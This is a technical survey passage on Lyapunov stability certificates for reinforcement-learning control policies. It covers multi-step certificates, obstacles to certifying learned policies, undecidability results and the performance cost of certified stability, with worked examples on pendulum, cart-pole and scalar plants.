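where the weights σᵢ(x) are not negative and have an average of at least 1, and α is a small decay rate, 0.02 in the experiments. V may rise for a while as long as this weighted average is low enough. That suits the swing-up, in which the pendulum has to move away from the top before it can reach it. A second network chooses the weights for each state, and both networks train on simulated trajectories of M steps.

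The section on joint training showed that V = x₁² + x₂² fails the one-step condition for the stable closed loop x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t). Starting from (0, 1), where V = 1, the next five values of V are 4.25, 4.06, 2.27, 1.004 and 0.39. From any starting state, five steps reduce V to less than 40% of its initial value. V therefore satisfies the multi-step condition with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step, so there is no need to find a better-shaped function.

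### Why a decrease on average is enough

If the weighted average is at most (1 − α)V(x), and the weights average at least 1, then at least one of the next M values of V is at most (1 − α)V(x). Applying the condition repeatedly, each time from the state where V has that smaller value, gives a sequence of states, each at most M steps after the last, along which V shrinks towards zero at least geometrically.

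Between these states V can rise, but only for a limited time. If the closed-loop map is continuous, a trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays within any chosen distance of it for the next M steps. This holds for every trajectory that starts in a small enough sublevel set of V. Each such trajectory returns to the set within M steps, and the same argument then applies again. The trajectory therefore stays within the chosen distance of the target and converges to it.

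When the condition holds only on a set S where V(x) < ρ, the trajectory may leave S temporarily, so S may not be invariant. For a proof on a bounded box, the verifier also has to show that the next M states all stay in the box. The trajectory is then back in S once V has fallen below its starting value, and S still lies inside the region of attraction.

If the weights do not depend on the state, the multi-step certificate also contains an ordinary Lyapunov function:

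W(x) = c₀V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with cᵢ = (σᵢ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M.

After one step, most terms cancel, and the change in W is the weighted average of the next M values of V minus c₀V(x). Since c₀ is at least 1, W falls by at least αV(x). In the five-step example, W is the sum of squared distances over five successive states, the construction Bof and colleagues use in their converse theorem. Any system that the multi-step condition proves stable therefore also has an ordinary Lyapunov function. The advantage of the multi-step condition is that V can be simple, whereas computing W requires M − 1 steps of the closed loop.

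Long and colleagues propose a different formula for W, with weights 1, β, β² and so on for a small β, but this W can increase even when the multi-step condition holds. Suppose M = 2, the weights σ are 0.5 and 1.5, and V takes the values 1, 2 and 0.6 on successive steps. The weighted average is 0.95, so the condition holds for a small enough α. With β = 0.2, which their rule permits, their sum rises from 1.4 to 2.12, while the sum with the weights cᵢ falls from 2.5 to 2.45. The error affects only this construction, and the multi-step condition remains sufficient.

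### Tests on the pendulum and the cart-pole

Long and colleagues trained certificates for policies from three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. For the pendulum, they looked M = 15 steps ahead and tested the condition at 10,000 random states for each policy. For a cart-pole that has to swing its pole up from below, they used M = 20 and a million test states. They left out the PPO policy on the cart-pole because it failed to stabilise the system from some starting states. For the other five policies, every tested state satisfied the condition. Training a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole.

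These results cover a swing-up task that earlier certified controllers did not, and they are good evidence that the policies work. They are not formal proofs, because Long and colleagues tested the fixed policies on samples instead of running a verifier. If a million independent random states all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.0003% of states would fail. In a four-dimensional box, however, failures making up that share of the volume could fill a smaller box with sides 4% as long. Trajectories could pass through a gap of that size in the certificate.

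The tests also exclude a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. Long and colleagues do this because policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the target instead of at it. Like other certificates that exclude such a ball, theirs could at best show that trajectories reach the ball.

For a policy that slightly misses its target, it may be better to prove a property other than stability from the start. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks in which the system must reach a goal region while avoiding unsafe states. The certificate V is at most β at every starting state and at least a larger number α at every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V must fall by at least ε in the next step. The system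 therefore can't reach an unsafe state before the goal, and because V has a lower bound, it must reach the goal within a limited number of steps. The proof doesn't have to show convergence to a point, which is the hardest part of a stability proof, but it also doesn't guarantee that the system stays in the goal region.

Mandal and colleagues apply this to a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning. To simplify the proof, they fix the values of V on the goal and unsafe states, so a network has to compute V only for the remaining states. For large state spaces, they train a series of certificates and verify them together. They also want the controller network to be small enough to verify, but someone certifying a finished policy cannot choose its size.

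### Formal proofs with the multi-step condition

The formally verified results of Long and colleagues are for controllers that they trained jointly with V. They used the method of Yang and colleagues but replaced the usual condition with the multi-step one. They fixed the weights σᵢ in advance, after a simple search over a few combinations, and used α,β-CROWN for the proofs. The table gives the size of the certified region for each number of steps.

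| Plant | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path-tracking car | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two plants. Verification took longer with more steps because α,β-CROWN has to bound every intermediate state, and the resulting looser bounds require more splitting.

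This pendulum is much easier to control than the one in the swing-up tests. Its motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it can lift the pendulum directly from any angle. A formal proof for one of the fixed swing-up policies would have to follow the closed loop for 15 steps instead of three, through a policy that was not kept small to make the proof easier. It would also have to handle weights that change from state to state. Long and colleagues say that such proofs remain computationally challenging with existing tools.

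## Why reinforcement learning policies are hard to certify

A policy can swing a pendulum upright in every simulation and still have no proof of stability. Any closed loop that converges fast enough has a Lyapunov function, but that function is hard to write in a compact form, find and check.

### Every exponentially stable loop has a certificate

A closed loop is exponentially stable if there are constants C and a, with a below 1, such that

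‖x(t)‖ ≤ C aᵗ ‖x(0)‖

from every starting state. Let V(x) be the sum of the squared distances from the target along the whole trajectory that starts at x:

V(x) = ‖x(0)‖² + ‖x(1)‖² + ‖x(2)‖² + …

The terms shrink geometrically, so the sum V is at most C²‖x‖²/(1 − a²). One step later the first term drops out, so V falls by exactly ‖x‖². This is at least a fraction κ = (1 − a²)/C² of V, which is the decrease a Lyapunov function needs. For the scalar plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with u = −1.5x, the sum is x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 4x²/3.

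The infinite sum can't be computed term by term for a neural policy, but the finite sum that Bof and colleagues use in their converse result is also a Lyapunov function if it has enough terms. With N terms, V changes by ‖x(N)‖² − ‖x‖² at each step, which is negative once C aᴺ is below 1. If C = 10 and a = 0.99, N must be at least 230. A verifier would then have to bound a chain of about 230 copies of the plant and the policy, and the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything. A small neural network might approximate the same V well enough, but someone would still have to find its weights.

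### Four reasons for a failed attempt

When an attempt at certification fails, the cause may be any of the following:

- The policy is unstable somewhere in the region. A simulated trajectory that diverges, or settles elsewhere, settles the matter. A state where V rises does not, because a different V might fall there.
- The policy is stable, but no function of the chosen form is a Lyapunov function for it.
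- A suitable function of that form exists, but training did not find it. Other random seeds may succeed.
- Training found a valid function, but the verifier ran out of time. This is likely if a thorough gradient search finds no violation.

Even two neurons can make the usual forms of V fail. Take the scalar plant with the policy

u = −4·ReLU(x) + 2.25·ReLU(−x).

A positive state x moves to −2x, and a negative state moves to −0.25x. From 1, the trajectory is −2, 0.5, −1, 0.25 and so on, so the distance from zero halves every two steps. With one state variable, the only quadratic Lyapunov candidates are positive multiples of x², and all of them quadruple on the step from 1 to −2. Higher-degree polynomials also fail, because a positive polynomial behaves like an even power of x close to zero, so it rises when a small positive x moves to −2x.

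But V = 8·ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)² halves at every step. It works because its kink is in the same place as the policy's. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) describes a search that can find such functions. The search looks for a polynomial in the state, the control input and the outputs of the policy's neurons, which makes V piecewise polynomial in the state. For a fixed degree, the search is a semidefinite program. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers, so a large network is not always hard to certify.

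Korda also proves that a polynomial in the state alone is enough on a bounded region if a twice-differentiable Lyapunov function with quadratic growth and decrease exists. He could not show that exponential stability guarantees that such a function exists. The two-neuron policy is a counterexample, because its loop is exponentially stable but the same argument near zero rules out such a function.

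### Policies that miss the target

Reinforcement learning does not usually force a policy to hold the system exactly at its target, and even a small constant error in the policy's output rules out a certificate centred on the target. For example, with u = −1.5x + 0.1, the scalar plant settles at 0.2 instead of 0.

The usual training objective barely penalises such an error. With a per-step cost of x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.99, an offset of 0.01 raises the total cost of a trajectory starting at x = 1 by only about 2%, from 4.32 to 4.42.

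Gill and Constantiescu (2025) show the effect on a pendulum in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared several trained policies, including one from SAC and one from LSAC, their variant of SAC. LSAC learns a Lyapunov function alongside the policy and penalises inputs that fail to decrease it. In their sample trajectories, the SAC policy holds the pendulum steady but farther from upright than the LSAC policy does. One trajectory per algorithm is limited evidence, but Long and colleagues excluded a ball around the target from their tests because of the same effect.

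One can leave the policy unchanged and move the centre of V to the equilibrium the system reaches. In the scalar example, (x − 0.2)² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, which proves convergence to 0.2. With more state variables, one can simulate the loop until it settles and then solve x = f(x, π(x)) for the exact equilibrium. If the application requires convergence to the original target, the policy has to change.

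### Discounted rewards

Even a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards can be unstable if the discount factor γ is too low. Long and colleagues work out the threshold for the scalar plant with cost x² + u² per step, where the optimal policy is linear and stabilises the plant only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.25 the policy is about u = −0.78x, so the state grows by 22% per step. The cost therefore grows by 49% per step, but each step is weighted only a quarter as much as the one before, so the discounted total is finite, at about 2.56 times the squared starting state. A larger input would stop the growth, but at this discount it would raise the immediate cost by more than it would reduce the discounted later costs.

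Discount factors in common use are far higher than 0.25, but the threshold depends on the plant and the cost. For a plant x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + 10,000u², the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.98. The threshold is this high because the instability is slow and the cost penalizes control heavily, so even a discount factor close to 1 can be too low.

Above the threshold the policy is stable, but a test can still fail to prove it. Long and colleagues apply a standard matrix test, which checks whether adding a quadratic term to the discounted value function gives a Lyapunov function. On the original scalar plant, this test succeeds only for γ above 0.809. A two-step version, which allows the candidate function to rise for one step, succeeds above 0.623, and versions with more steps approach the true threshold of 1/3.

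This gap comes from the tests, not the policy. With one state variable and a linear policy, every quadratic function centred on zero decreases at each step if the closed loop is stable. At γ = 0.5, for example, the optimal policy multiplies the state by 0.72, so x² falls to 52% of its value at each step. This proves stability, although both matrix tests fail. The one-step test is weak because it doesn't use the policy's formula. In this example, it replaces the discounted cost with the undiscounted optimum, 4.24x², which is larger, and the cost of the current step with x², which is smaller.

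If the policy is stable, the remedy is a better test or a more flexible V. If the discount factor γ is below the threshold, only retraining with a higher γ or a different cost function will help. The calculation assumes an optimal policy. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, point out that it is difficult to guarantee that a learned policy is optimal, so a high γ does not by itself establish stability.

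### Paths that first lead away from the target

When a pendulum with a weak motor swings up, any V that measures distance from the upright position must sometimes rise. An ordinary Lyapunov function for the swing-up must rank states by how much of the manoeuvre remains, so a state near the top but moving too slowly may need a higher value than one far below it with enough momentum. A quadratic function cannot produce this ranking, and a network that can may be difficult to train and bound. Multi-step certificates reduce this difficulty.

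No continuous policy can bring a fully rotating pendulum to the top from every state. The pendulum's angle and velocity form a cylinder, and the states in which it is at rest form a loop around that cylinder. As the system runs, a continuous policy can stretch and bend this loop but cannot tear it. If every state converged to a stable upright position, the loop would shrink to a point, which a loop around a cylinder cannot do without tearing. For instance, a hanging pendulum can start by swinging left or right, and between the states that lead to each direction there is one from which the pendulum never gets to the top.

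A formal certificate for a continuous policy must therefore leave some states out. Random tests would probably never find these states, because they may occupy no area. So the perfect scores that Long and colleagues report on random pendulum states do not rule out a few exceptions.

### Policies that switch between extremes

Many trained policies mostly use the largest permitted inputs, a pattern called bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain this with optimal control theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*. If the plant is affine in the input u and the reward does not depend on u, the quantity to maximise at each moment is linear in u. A linear function on an interval has its maximum at an end, so full force in one direction is best unless the slope is zero. A cost proportional to |u| adds zero input as a third option, while a cost proportional to u²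 generally favours intermediate inputs.

Seyde and colleagues tested how closely real policies follow this pattern. They modified four reinforcement learning algorithms so that the policy could choose only the two extremes of each input. On most of the simulated tasks, which included walking and running robots, these policies performed about as well as the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted policies also chose extreme inputs most of the time on several tasks. On the cart-pole, they used extreme inputs to swing the pole up and then inputs near zero to hold it there.

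A verifier can easily bound a saturated control input that stays at one limit throughout a region. Where the policy switches between limits, the input can reach both extremes within a small box of states, so the bounds are loose and the verifier has to split the box many times.

Pure switching can also prevent convergence. On the scalar plant, let u be −1 for positive x and +1 for negative x. The state never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, but from 0.2 it goes to −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and back to 0.2, and repeats this cycle forever. In Seyde and colleagues' experiments, policies restricted to extreme inputs could swing up and balance the cart-pole, but kept losing reward because they could not apply small inputs. Penalising large inputs during training makes bang-bang behaviour less common, but according to Seyde and colleagues it can also reduce exploration, so training may miss good policies.

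If a policy is discontinuous, a stable closed loop may have no continuous Lyapunov function. Suppose a policy for the scalar plant halves any state up to 0.5, moves the state 1 to 0, and moves every other state above 0.5 to 1. Every trajectory then converges to 0. Because states x close to 1 move to 1, a Lyapunov function V would need V(1) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). If V is continuous, V(x) approaches V(1) as x approaches 1, so V(1) ≤ (1 − κ)V(1). This is possible only if V(1) is zero, but V(1) must be positive by definition. The sum of squared future distances still decreases along every trajectory, but it jumps from nearly 2 to 1 at x = 1, so no ordinary neural network can represent it.

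This loop is also useless in practice. If rounding or a gust of wind leaves the state at 1.0001 instead of 1, the next step leads back to about 1, and the system may never reach zero. Kellett and Teel (2005) prove in *On the robustness of KL-stability for difference inclusions* that a continuous Lyapunov function implies robust stability, meaning stability that survives sufficiently small disturbances. So if a stable loop lacks this robustness, every search for a continuous V must fail because of a real weakness in the policy.

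One remedy is to analyse a more cautious model, in which the next state at a jump can be any value that the loop approaches from nearby states. In the example, the state 1 could then stay at 1, so this model is unstable. *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations* (Kellett and Teel, 2002) shows that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if such a model is stable whichever values occur. Standard networks with clipped outputs are continuous, so this problem mainly concerns policies that choose from a list of actions. *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) notes that model predictive control can also produce discontinuous loops.

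### States that training rarely visits

A certificate covers every state in a region, but reinforcement learning improves a policy mainly at the states it visits. Suppose the policy for the scalar plant is trained only from starts between −0.5 and 0.5, where it learns u = −1.5x. Outside that range its output happens to stay constant, at −0.75 above the range and 0.75 below it. From x = 0.7 the state still recovers, moving through 0.65, 0.55 and 0.35, but from x = 0.8 it moves through 0.85, 0.95 and 1.15 and diverges. With the limit |u| ≤ 1, a better policy could recover from any start below 1, but this one fails from 0.75 upwards.

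An attempt to certify this policy for all |x| < 1 must fail, although a proof for |x| < 0.7 is easy. The policy's owner can accept the smaller region or retrain with starting states from the larger one. Kushwaha and Biron list a related open problem for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning, which is whether a learned certificate remains valid in states unlike those in the training data.

Without a model of the plant, checking a candidate Lyapunov function V pointwise would require data from every state and its successor, as Han and colleagues point out. They instead prove that if V decreases by enough on average over a finite set of trajectories, the system is mean-square stable with a probability that rises with the number and length of the trajectories. The starting states must cover a neighbourhood of the target, so the method cannot rely only on the states a policy tends to visit.

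The average change in V can hide rare failures. If V falls by 0.1 at 99.9% of the sampled states and rises by 1 at the rest, the average change is still about −0.099. The theorem excludes some dangerous cases by assuming, among other things, that the distribution of states under the policy converges to a single limit. A finite set of trajectories can't confirm this assumption, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers every state.

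### A limit in principle

No program can correctly decide the stability of every neural control loop, however much time it has. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, prove this for loops of the form

x(t+1) = sat(Ax(t)),

where A is a matrix of rational numbers and sat clips each component to the range from −1 to 1. The question is whether the loop is globally asymptotically stable, so that every start converges to zero and nearby starts stay close. The proof uses the fact that such loops can imitate any computer program, with the state storing the program's memory. It builds on an earlier result that no algorithm can always determine whether a given program halts from every possible configuration.

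Korda observed that these loops are also neural control loops. Since

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

a network with one hidden layer can compute sat(Ax) exactly. Connected to the plant x(t+1) = u(t), whose next state is simply the control input, it gives the loop that Blondel and colleagues study. Stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants with ReLU policies.

Restricting the question to a bounded region does not help here, because every trajectory enters the box between −1 and 1 after one step. Blondel and colleagues show that three state variables are enough to cause the difficulty in continuous piecewise linear loops. An earlier paper, *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000), shows that two are enough if the loop may be discontinuous.

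Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that eventually confirms every stable loop of this form but may run forever on an unstable one. It first checks the eigenvalues of A, which determine stability near zero. Then it computes the set of states reachable from the box after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when the whole set lies strictly inside the box. From then on nothing saturates, and the loop converges like a linear one.

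There is also no way to calculate in advance how long a saturated loop might take to bring every state to zero. If a linear loop with n state variables brings every state exactly to zero, it does so within n steps. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many values of n, some saturated loop also brings every state exactly to zero but needs more than 2ⁿ steps. The same is true with any other computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ. For the same reason, Korda cannot give a general formula for how large his semidefinite programs must be, and a failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy is unstable.

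Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proves that model predictive control of linear plants has the same problem, even when the controller plans only one step ahead. The problem also arises with smooth dynamics. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, confirms a conjecture by the mathematician Vladimir Arnold about continuous-time systems whose equations are polynomials. According to *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), AI systems helped with the proof, and Korda provides a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

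These results concern policies as a class and imply little about any particular one. The hard cases in the proofs are loops built to carry out computations, and a policy that balances a pole need not resemble them. A practical requirement can also make the question decidable. For a ReLU policy on a linear plant, a program can always determine whether every state in a box enters a smaller box within 100 steps, because the 100-step map consists of finitely many linear pieces. However, there may be so many pieces that the check takes too long.

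Joint training avoids the undecidable question because it needs only one controller for which a proof succeeds, and it can discard any controller for which the proof fails. Someone who must certify a fixed policy can't switch to a different controller.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that applies the same certification procedure to both reinforcement learning policies and jointly trained ones. Long and colleagues come closest, but they formally verified only the jointly trained controllers, and the two pendulums they used differed.

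Gill and Constantiescu compare three pendulum policies trained with algorithms that use Lyapunov functions. Along simulated trajectories, the function learned by LSAC violated the decrease condition least often. However, each policy had its own Lyapunov function, so the differences could come from the functions as well as the policies. None of the policies was trained jointly with a formal verifier.

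The individual obstacles are therefore well established, but it is unknown how often each one prevents a proof in practice. An experiment could measure this by training both kinds of policy on the same plant, with the same input limits and network size, then freezing the policies and using one certifier to search for a Lyapunov function V for each, with the same time limit.

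## What certified stability costs in performance

A certified controller can perform worse than an uncertified one in several ways. It may use more energy or correct errors less well, which reinforcement learning researchers measure as lost reward and control engineers measure as a higher control cost. It may respond more slowly. Its operator may have to keep it inside the certified region, even if it would also work outside. Training and verification also take time. These losses need not occur together. On the planar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues obtained a much larger certified region with about a fifth more computing time, but they compare mainly region size and verification time, so we can learn little about energy or speed from their results.

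### Three sources of loss

Fix a plant, its input limits, a set of starting states and a control cost J, where lower is better. Four optimal values then matter:

- J₀ is the lowest cost that any controller can achieve.
- J₁ is the lowest cost among controllers that make the closed loop stable.
- J₂ is the lowest cost among stable controllers that have a certificate of the chosen form, such as a quadratic V with a fixed decrease rate κ.
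- J₃ is the lowest cost among controllers whose certificate the chosen verifier can prove within its time limit.

Each group of controllers contains the next, so the cost cannot fall from J₀ to J₃. Requiring stability raises the cost by J₁ − J₀, the certificate's form adds J₂ − J₁, and the verifier adds J₃ − J₂.

Experiments rarely measure these values directly, because training seldom finds the best controller in any group. A measured gap between two trained controllers also depends on how far each training run fell short of the best controller in its group. If the unconstrained run went badly, the certified controller can even perform better.

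### The three prices on the scalar plant

For the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with a cost of x² + u² per step and no discounting, requiring stability does not raise the minimum total cost. A controller that lets the state diverge has an infinite total cost, so the controller with the lowest cost, the LQR u = −1.618x, is stable even without that requirement. Its total cost is 4.24 times the squared starting state.

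If the cost is u² alone, the cheapest controller does nothing, and the state doubles at every step. Bringing the state to zero then costs at least three times the squared starting state. This follows from

u² + 3(2x + u)² − 3x² = (2u + 3x)²,

which is never negative, so each step costs at least as much as the fall in 3x². The controller u = −1.5x makes the right-hand side zero and achieves the minimum. Here the entire cost is the price of stability.

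Discounting can have a milder effect. At a discount factor of 0.25, the optimal policy is unstable and has a discounted cost of 2.56 times the squared starting state. Any linear policy that stabilises the plant has a discounted cost of more than 2.66 times the squared starting state, which is at least 4% higher.

Requiring a particular form of certificate can also reduce performance, but doesn't always. With the undiscounted cost x² + u², suppose the certificate must be V = x² with a decrease rate κ chosen in advance. The LQR multiplies x² by 0.146 at each step, so it satisfies the condition for every κ up to about 0.854. A higher κ forces the controller to use larger inputs than are optimal for this cost. The last column of the table gives the largest distance from zero at which an input of size 1 can still achieve the required decrease.

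| Required κ | Cheapest controller | Extra cost | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.854 | u = −1.618x | 0% | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | u = −1.776x | 3% | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | u = −1.9x | 10% | 0.53 |

As κ approaches 1, the controller approaches u = −2x, which reaches zero in one step and costs 18% more than the LQR.

A certificate can also be so restrictive that a stable policy fails it, and a designer who requires the certificate may then give up performance just to pass. At a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal policy for the scalar plant is stable but fails the one-step matrix test that Long and colleagues apply. The optimal policy begins to pass when the discount factor used in training is raised to about 0.81, but its cost, measured with the original discount factor, is then about 5.6% higher. With the two-step test, a discount factor of about 0.62 is enough, and the cost rises by only 1.5%.

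The performance lost to verification depends on what makes a proof feasible. Wei and colleagues limit how steeply the controller can react, which makes its output easier to bound. On the scalar plant, a maximum slope of 1.5 raises the undiscounted cost by 2% over the LQR, but a maximum of 1.2 raises it by 60%. No performance is lost if an easily bounded network computes the same controller as one that is hard to bound.

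Some poor results have causes other than these requirements. The joint training example for this plant required only κ = 0.1 and ignored control cost, so training stopped at about u = −1.09x. That controller has three times the cost of the LQR, which satisfies the same condition. The controller that applies the smallest sufficient input, computed from a control Lyapunov function, performed poorly for a similar reason.

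### Guarantees against the worst disturbance

In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) measured how much a stability guarantee reduces performance when the plant is subject to disturbances of limited size. They first design a robust LQR, a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function V that decreases at a fixed rate even under the worst permitted disturbance. At each state, V defines a set of inputs that guarantee this decrease. A neural network proposes an input, and a projection replaces it with the nearest input in the set. This resembles the filters described earlier, but training differentiates through the projection, so the network learns to perform well with it in place.

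They trained networks with and without the projection, using both a model-based method that uses the true dynamics and PPO, which does not need them. The table gives the average quadratic cost over 50 test episodes with ordinary disturbances. The limit on the disturbance depends only on the state for the first synthetic plant, and on both the state and the input for the second.

| Plant | Unconstrained, model-based | Unconstrained, PPO | Robust LQR | Projected, model-based | Projected, PPO |
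|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic plant | 16 | 21 | 253 | 69 | 33 |
| Second synthetic plant | 15 | 82 | 199 | 69 | 80 |
| Cart-pole | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Planar quadrotor | 2.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Microgrid | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the model-based method, the guarantee multiplied the average cost by 2.7 to 4.6 on the first four plants. With PPO, it raised the cost by 57% on the first plant and by at most 17% on the others. The increase was probably smaller with PPO because, without the projection, PPO was usually much farther from the best known cost. The better of the two projected networks had 2.1, 4.6, 2.3 and 3.3 times the cost of the better unconstrained one on the first four plants, and almost the same cost on the microgrid.

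These factors are probably higher than they would be for stability alone, because the guarantee covers every disturbance within the limits and relies on a single quadratic V designed for a linear controller. A different V might permit inputs that perform better, but the experiment does not separate the effect of V from the effect of covering disturbances.

Donti and colleagues then tested each controller against disturbances chosen to be as damaging as possible within the limits. The unconstrained model-based networks became unstable on four of the five plants, and their cost on the quadrotor rose from 2.5 to 546. The projected networks remained stable on all five, with quadrotor costs of about 26. But a stability guarantee only loosely limits the worst-case cost. On the microgrid, the projected networks' costs rose to 7.7 and 8.9 under the worst disturbances, while the robust LQR's rose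 only to 0.99. Their average cost there had been only slightly lower than the robust LQR's, at 0.61 against 0.73.

### Costs that depend on when the test ends

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, argue that joint training neglects performance because it trains on separate states instead of whole trajectories. Their remedy is to learn V together with a supply rate w(x, u), a function that limits how fast V can rise under each input:

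V̇ ≤ w(x, u) for every state x and input u.

The supply rate w is quadratic in u, so the input that minimizes it has a closed-form formula. If the minimum is negative everywhere except at the target, V falls with that input and the closed loop is stable. For the plant ẋ = x + u, one valid choice is V = 2.41x² and w = 4.83x² + 4.83xu + u². The minimum of w is −x², at u = −2.41x. This input is also the LQR controller for the cost x² + u².

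Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is optimal for a cost defined by V and w. During training, an extra loss term pulls that cost towards the one the designer wants. They check the final functions with dReal.

They compared this method with their own implementation of joint Lyapunov training and with a neural controller trained only to reduce the cost along simulated trajectories. The table gives average costs over 30 random starts. On the circuit, which is linear, they used an LQR in place of joint training. One version of the pendulum controller has memory, so its output also depends on the past.

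| Plant | Joint Lyapunov training | Dissipativity, no cost term | Dissipativity, with cost term | Trained on cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 19.5 (LQR) | 34.4 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| Pendulum | 119.7 | 75.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Pendulum, with memory | 125.7 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Rod on a cart | 3191.2 | 412.9 | 361.3 | 284.0 |

Wang and colleagues found that the controller trained only on cost does not stabilise the circuit. It can still appear to beat the LQR, which is optimal for a linear plant with this cost, because the test trajectories end before the instability adds much to the cost. The difference between 15.0 and 19.5 therefore does not measure the performance lost by requiring stability.

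The same effect occurs in the scalar plant. Over two steps, the cost is 4.00 times the squared starting state under u = −0.9x and 4.15 times under the LQR. But u = −0.9x makes the state grow by 10% per step, so its cost grows without limit as the test gets longer. Donti and colleagues use episodes of 2 to 10 seconds, so some of their unconstrained controllers could have a similar advantage.

The largest gaps in the table are between controllers with guarantees. On the rod, the controller from joint Lyapunov training had almost nine times the control cost of the one from the dissipativity method with the cost term. Adding that term also reduced the control cost on the circuit from 34.4 to 19.5, the same as the LQR's. So a certified controller can perform well if training rewards performance, at least on these small plants. The comparison with joint training is less certain, because other researchers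 might have tuned it better.

### Stability built into the controller

The second loss of performance, which comes from the certificate's form, can be avoided in principle. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) considers plants that are already stable, including those stabilised by a first controller. It shows how to write every controller that keeps the plant stable in terms of one freely chosen stable system, and every choice of that system gives a stable closed loop. Stability here means that disturbances with a finite total size cause deviations with a finite total size. Training can then minimise any objective without a stability constraint, and stopping at any time leaves a controller that keeps the plant stable.

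A computer cannot search over all stable systems, so training uses a family of networks that are stable for any weights. In *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025) point out that the best controller may lie outside this family, though they expect the loss in performance to be small if the networks are expressive enough. They also stress that the stability guarantee does not ensure that the controller is optimal or that the state and input stay within their limits.

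*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller of this kind, the Youla-REN. It starts from a stabilising base controller and an observer that predicts the next sensor reading. A learned network with memory receives only the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, and adds a correction to the base controller's output. The network is stable for any weights. With an accurate model of a linear plant, the correction does not affect the prediction error, so it cannot create an unstable feedback loop.

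Barbara and colleagues' most useful test of how much guaranteeing stability reduces performance uses a linearised cart-pole whose pole weighs between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The controller does not know the exact weight. To allow for this model error, they also limited how strongly the network could react. They compared the Youla-REN with unrestricted networks, including LSTMs, a common type of network with memory.

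Many unrestricted networks never learned to stabilise the plant. The LSTMs that improved on the base controller reached about the same final cost as the Youla-REN, but only after many more rounds of training. Their cost also jumped repeatedly during training, and the best one became unstable in tests that ran longer than its training episodes. The guarantee therefore did not noticeably raise the final cost, and it made training quicker. Barbara and colleagues note that more tuning or longer training episodes might produce a stable unrestricted network. The Youla-REN also had a base controller and an observer to start from, so prior knowledge explains some of its advantage.

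Barbara and colleagues also compared several controllers that all guarantee stability on this cart-pole. In one, the learned network receives the raw sensor reading instead of the prediction error. The network's correction affects the raw reading much more strongly than it affects the prediction error, so the network must be much weaker to guarantee stability. According to the settings in the paper, it could react only about 1/230 as strongly as in the Youla-REN, and performance was far worse. This is the clearest measurement of the second kind of performance loss, because the plant and the cost function stayed the same while the way of guaranteeing stability changed.

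Another of their plants has a cost that depends only on the input, so the lowest-cost policy is to do nothing and let the system become unstable. The Youla-REN remained stable and substantially reduced the base controller's cost, but it cannot match the zero cost of doing nothing, and that difference is the performance lost by requiring stability.

### A smaller region for the weak pendulum

When the motor is weak, a smaller usable region can matter more than the control cost. On the swing-up pendulum, reinforcement learning policies succeeded from every state that Long and colleagues sampled, while earlier certified regions covered only states near upright.

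The torque limit explains much of this difference. Gravity's torque on the pendulum grows with the sine of its angle from upright. A motor with a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal can raise it from rest directly to upright only if it starts within about 12 degrees of the top.

Most certified results are for strong motors. Shi and colleagues tested a pendulum with torque limits of 8.15 and 1.02 times the holding torque. The lower limit reduced their certified area by only 9%, from 505 to 458, because both motors can lift the pendulum directly. These results do not show how large a region they could certify for a motor that has to swing the pendulum up.

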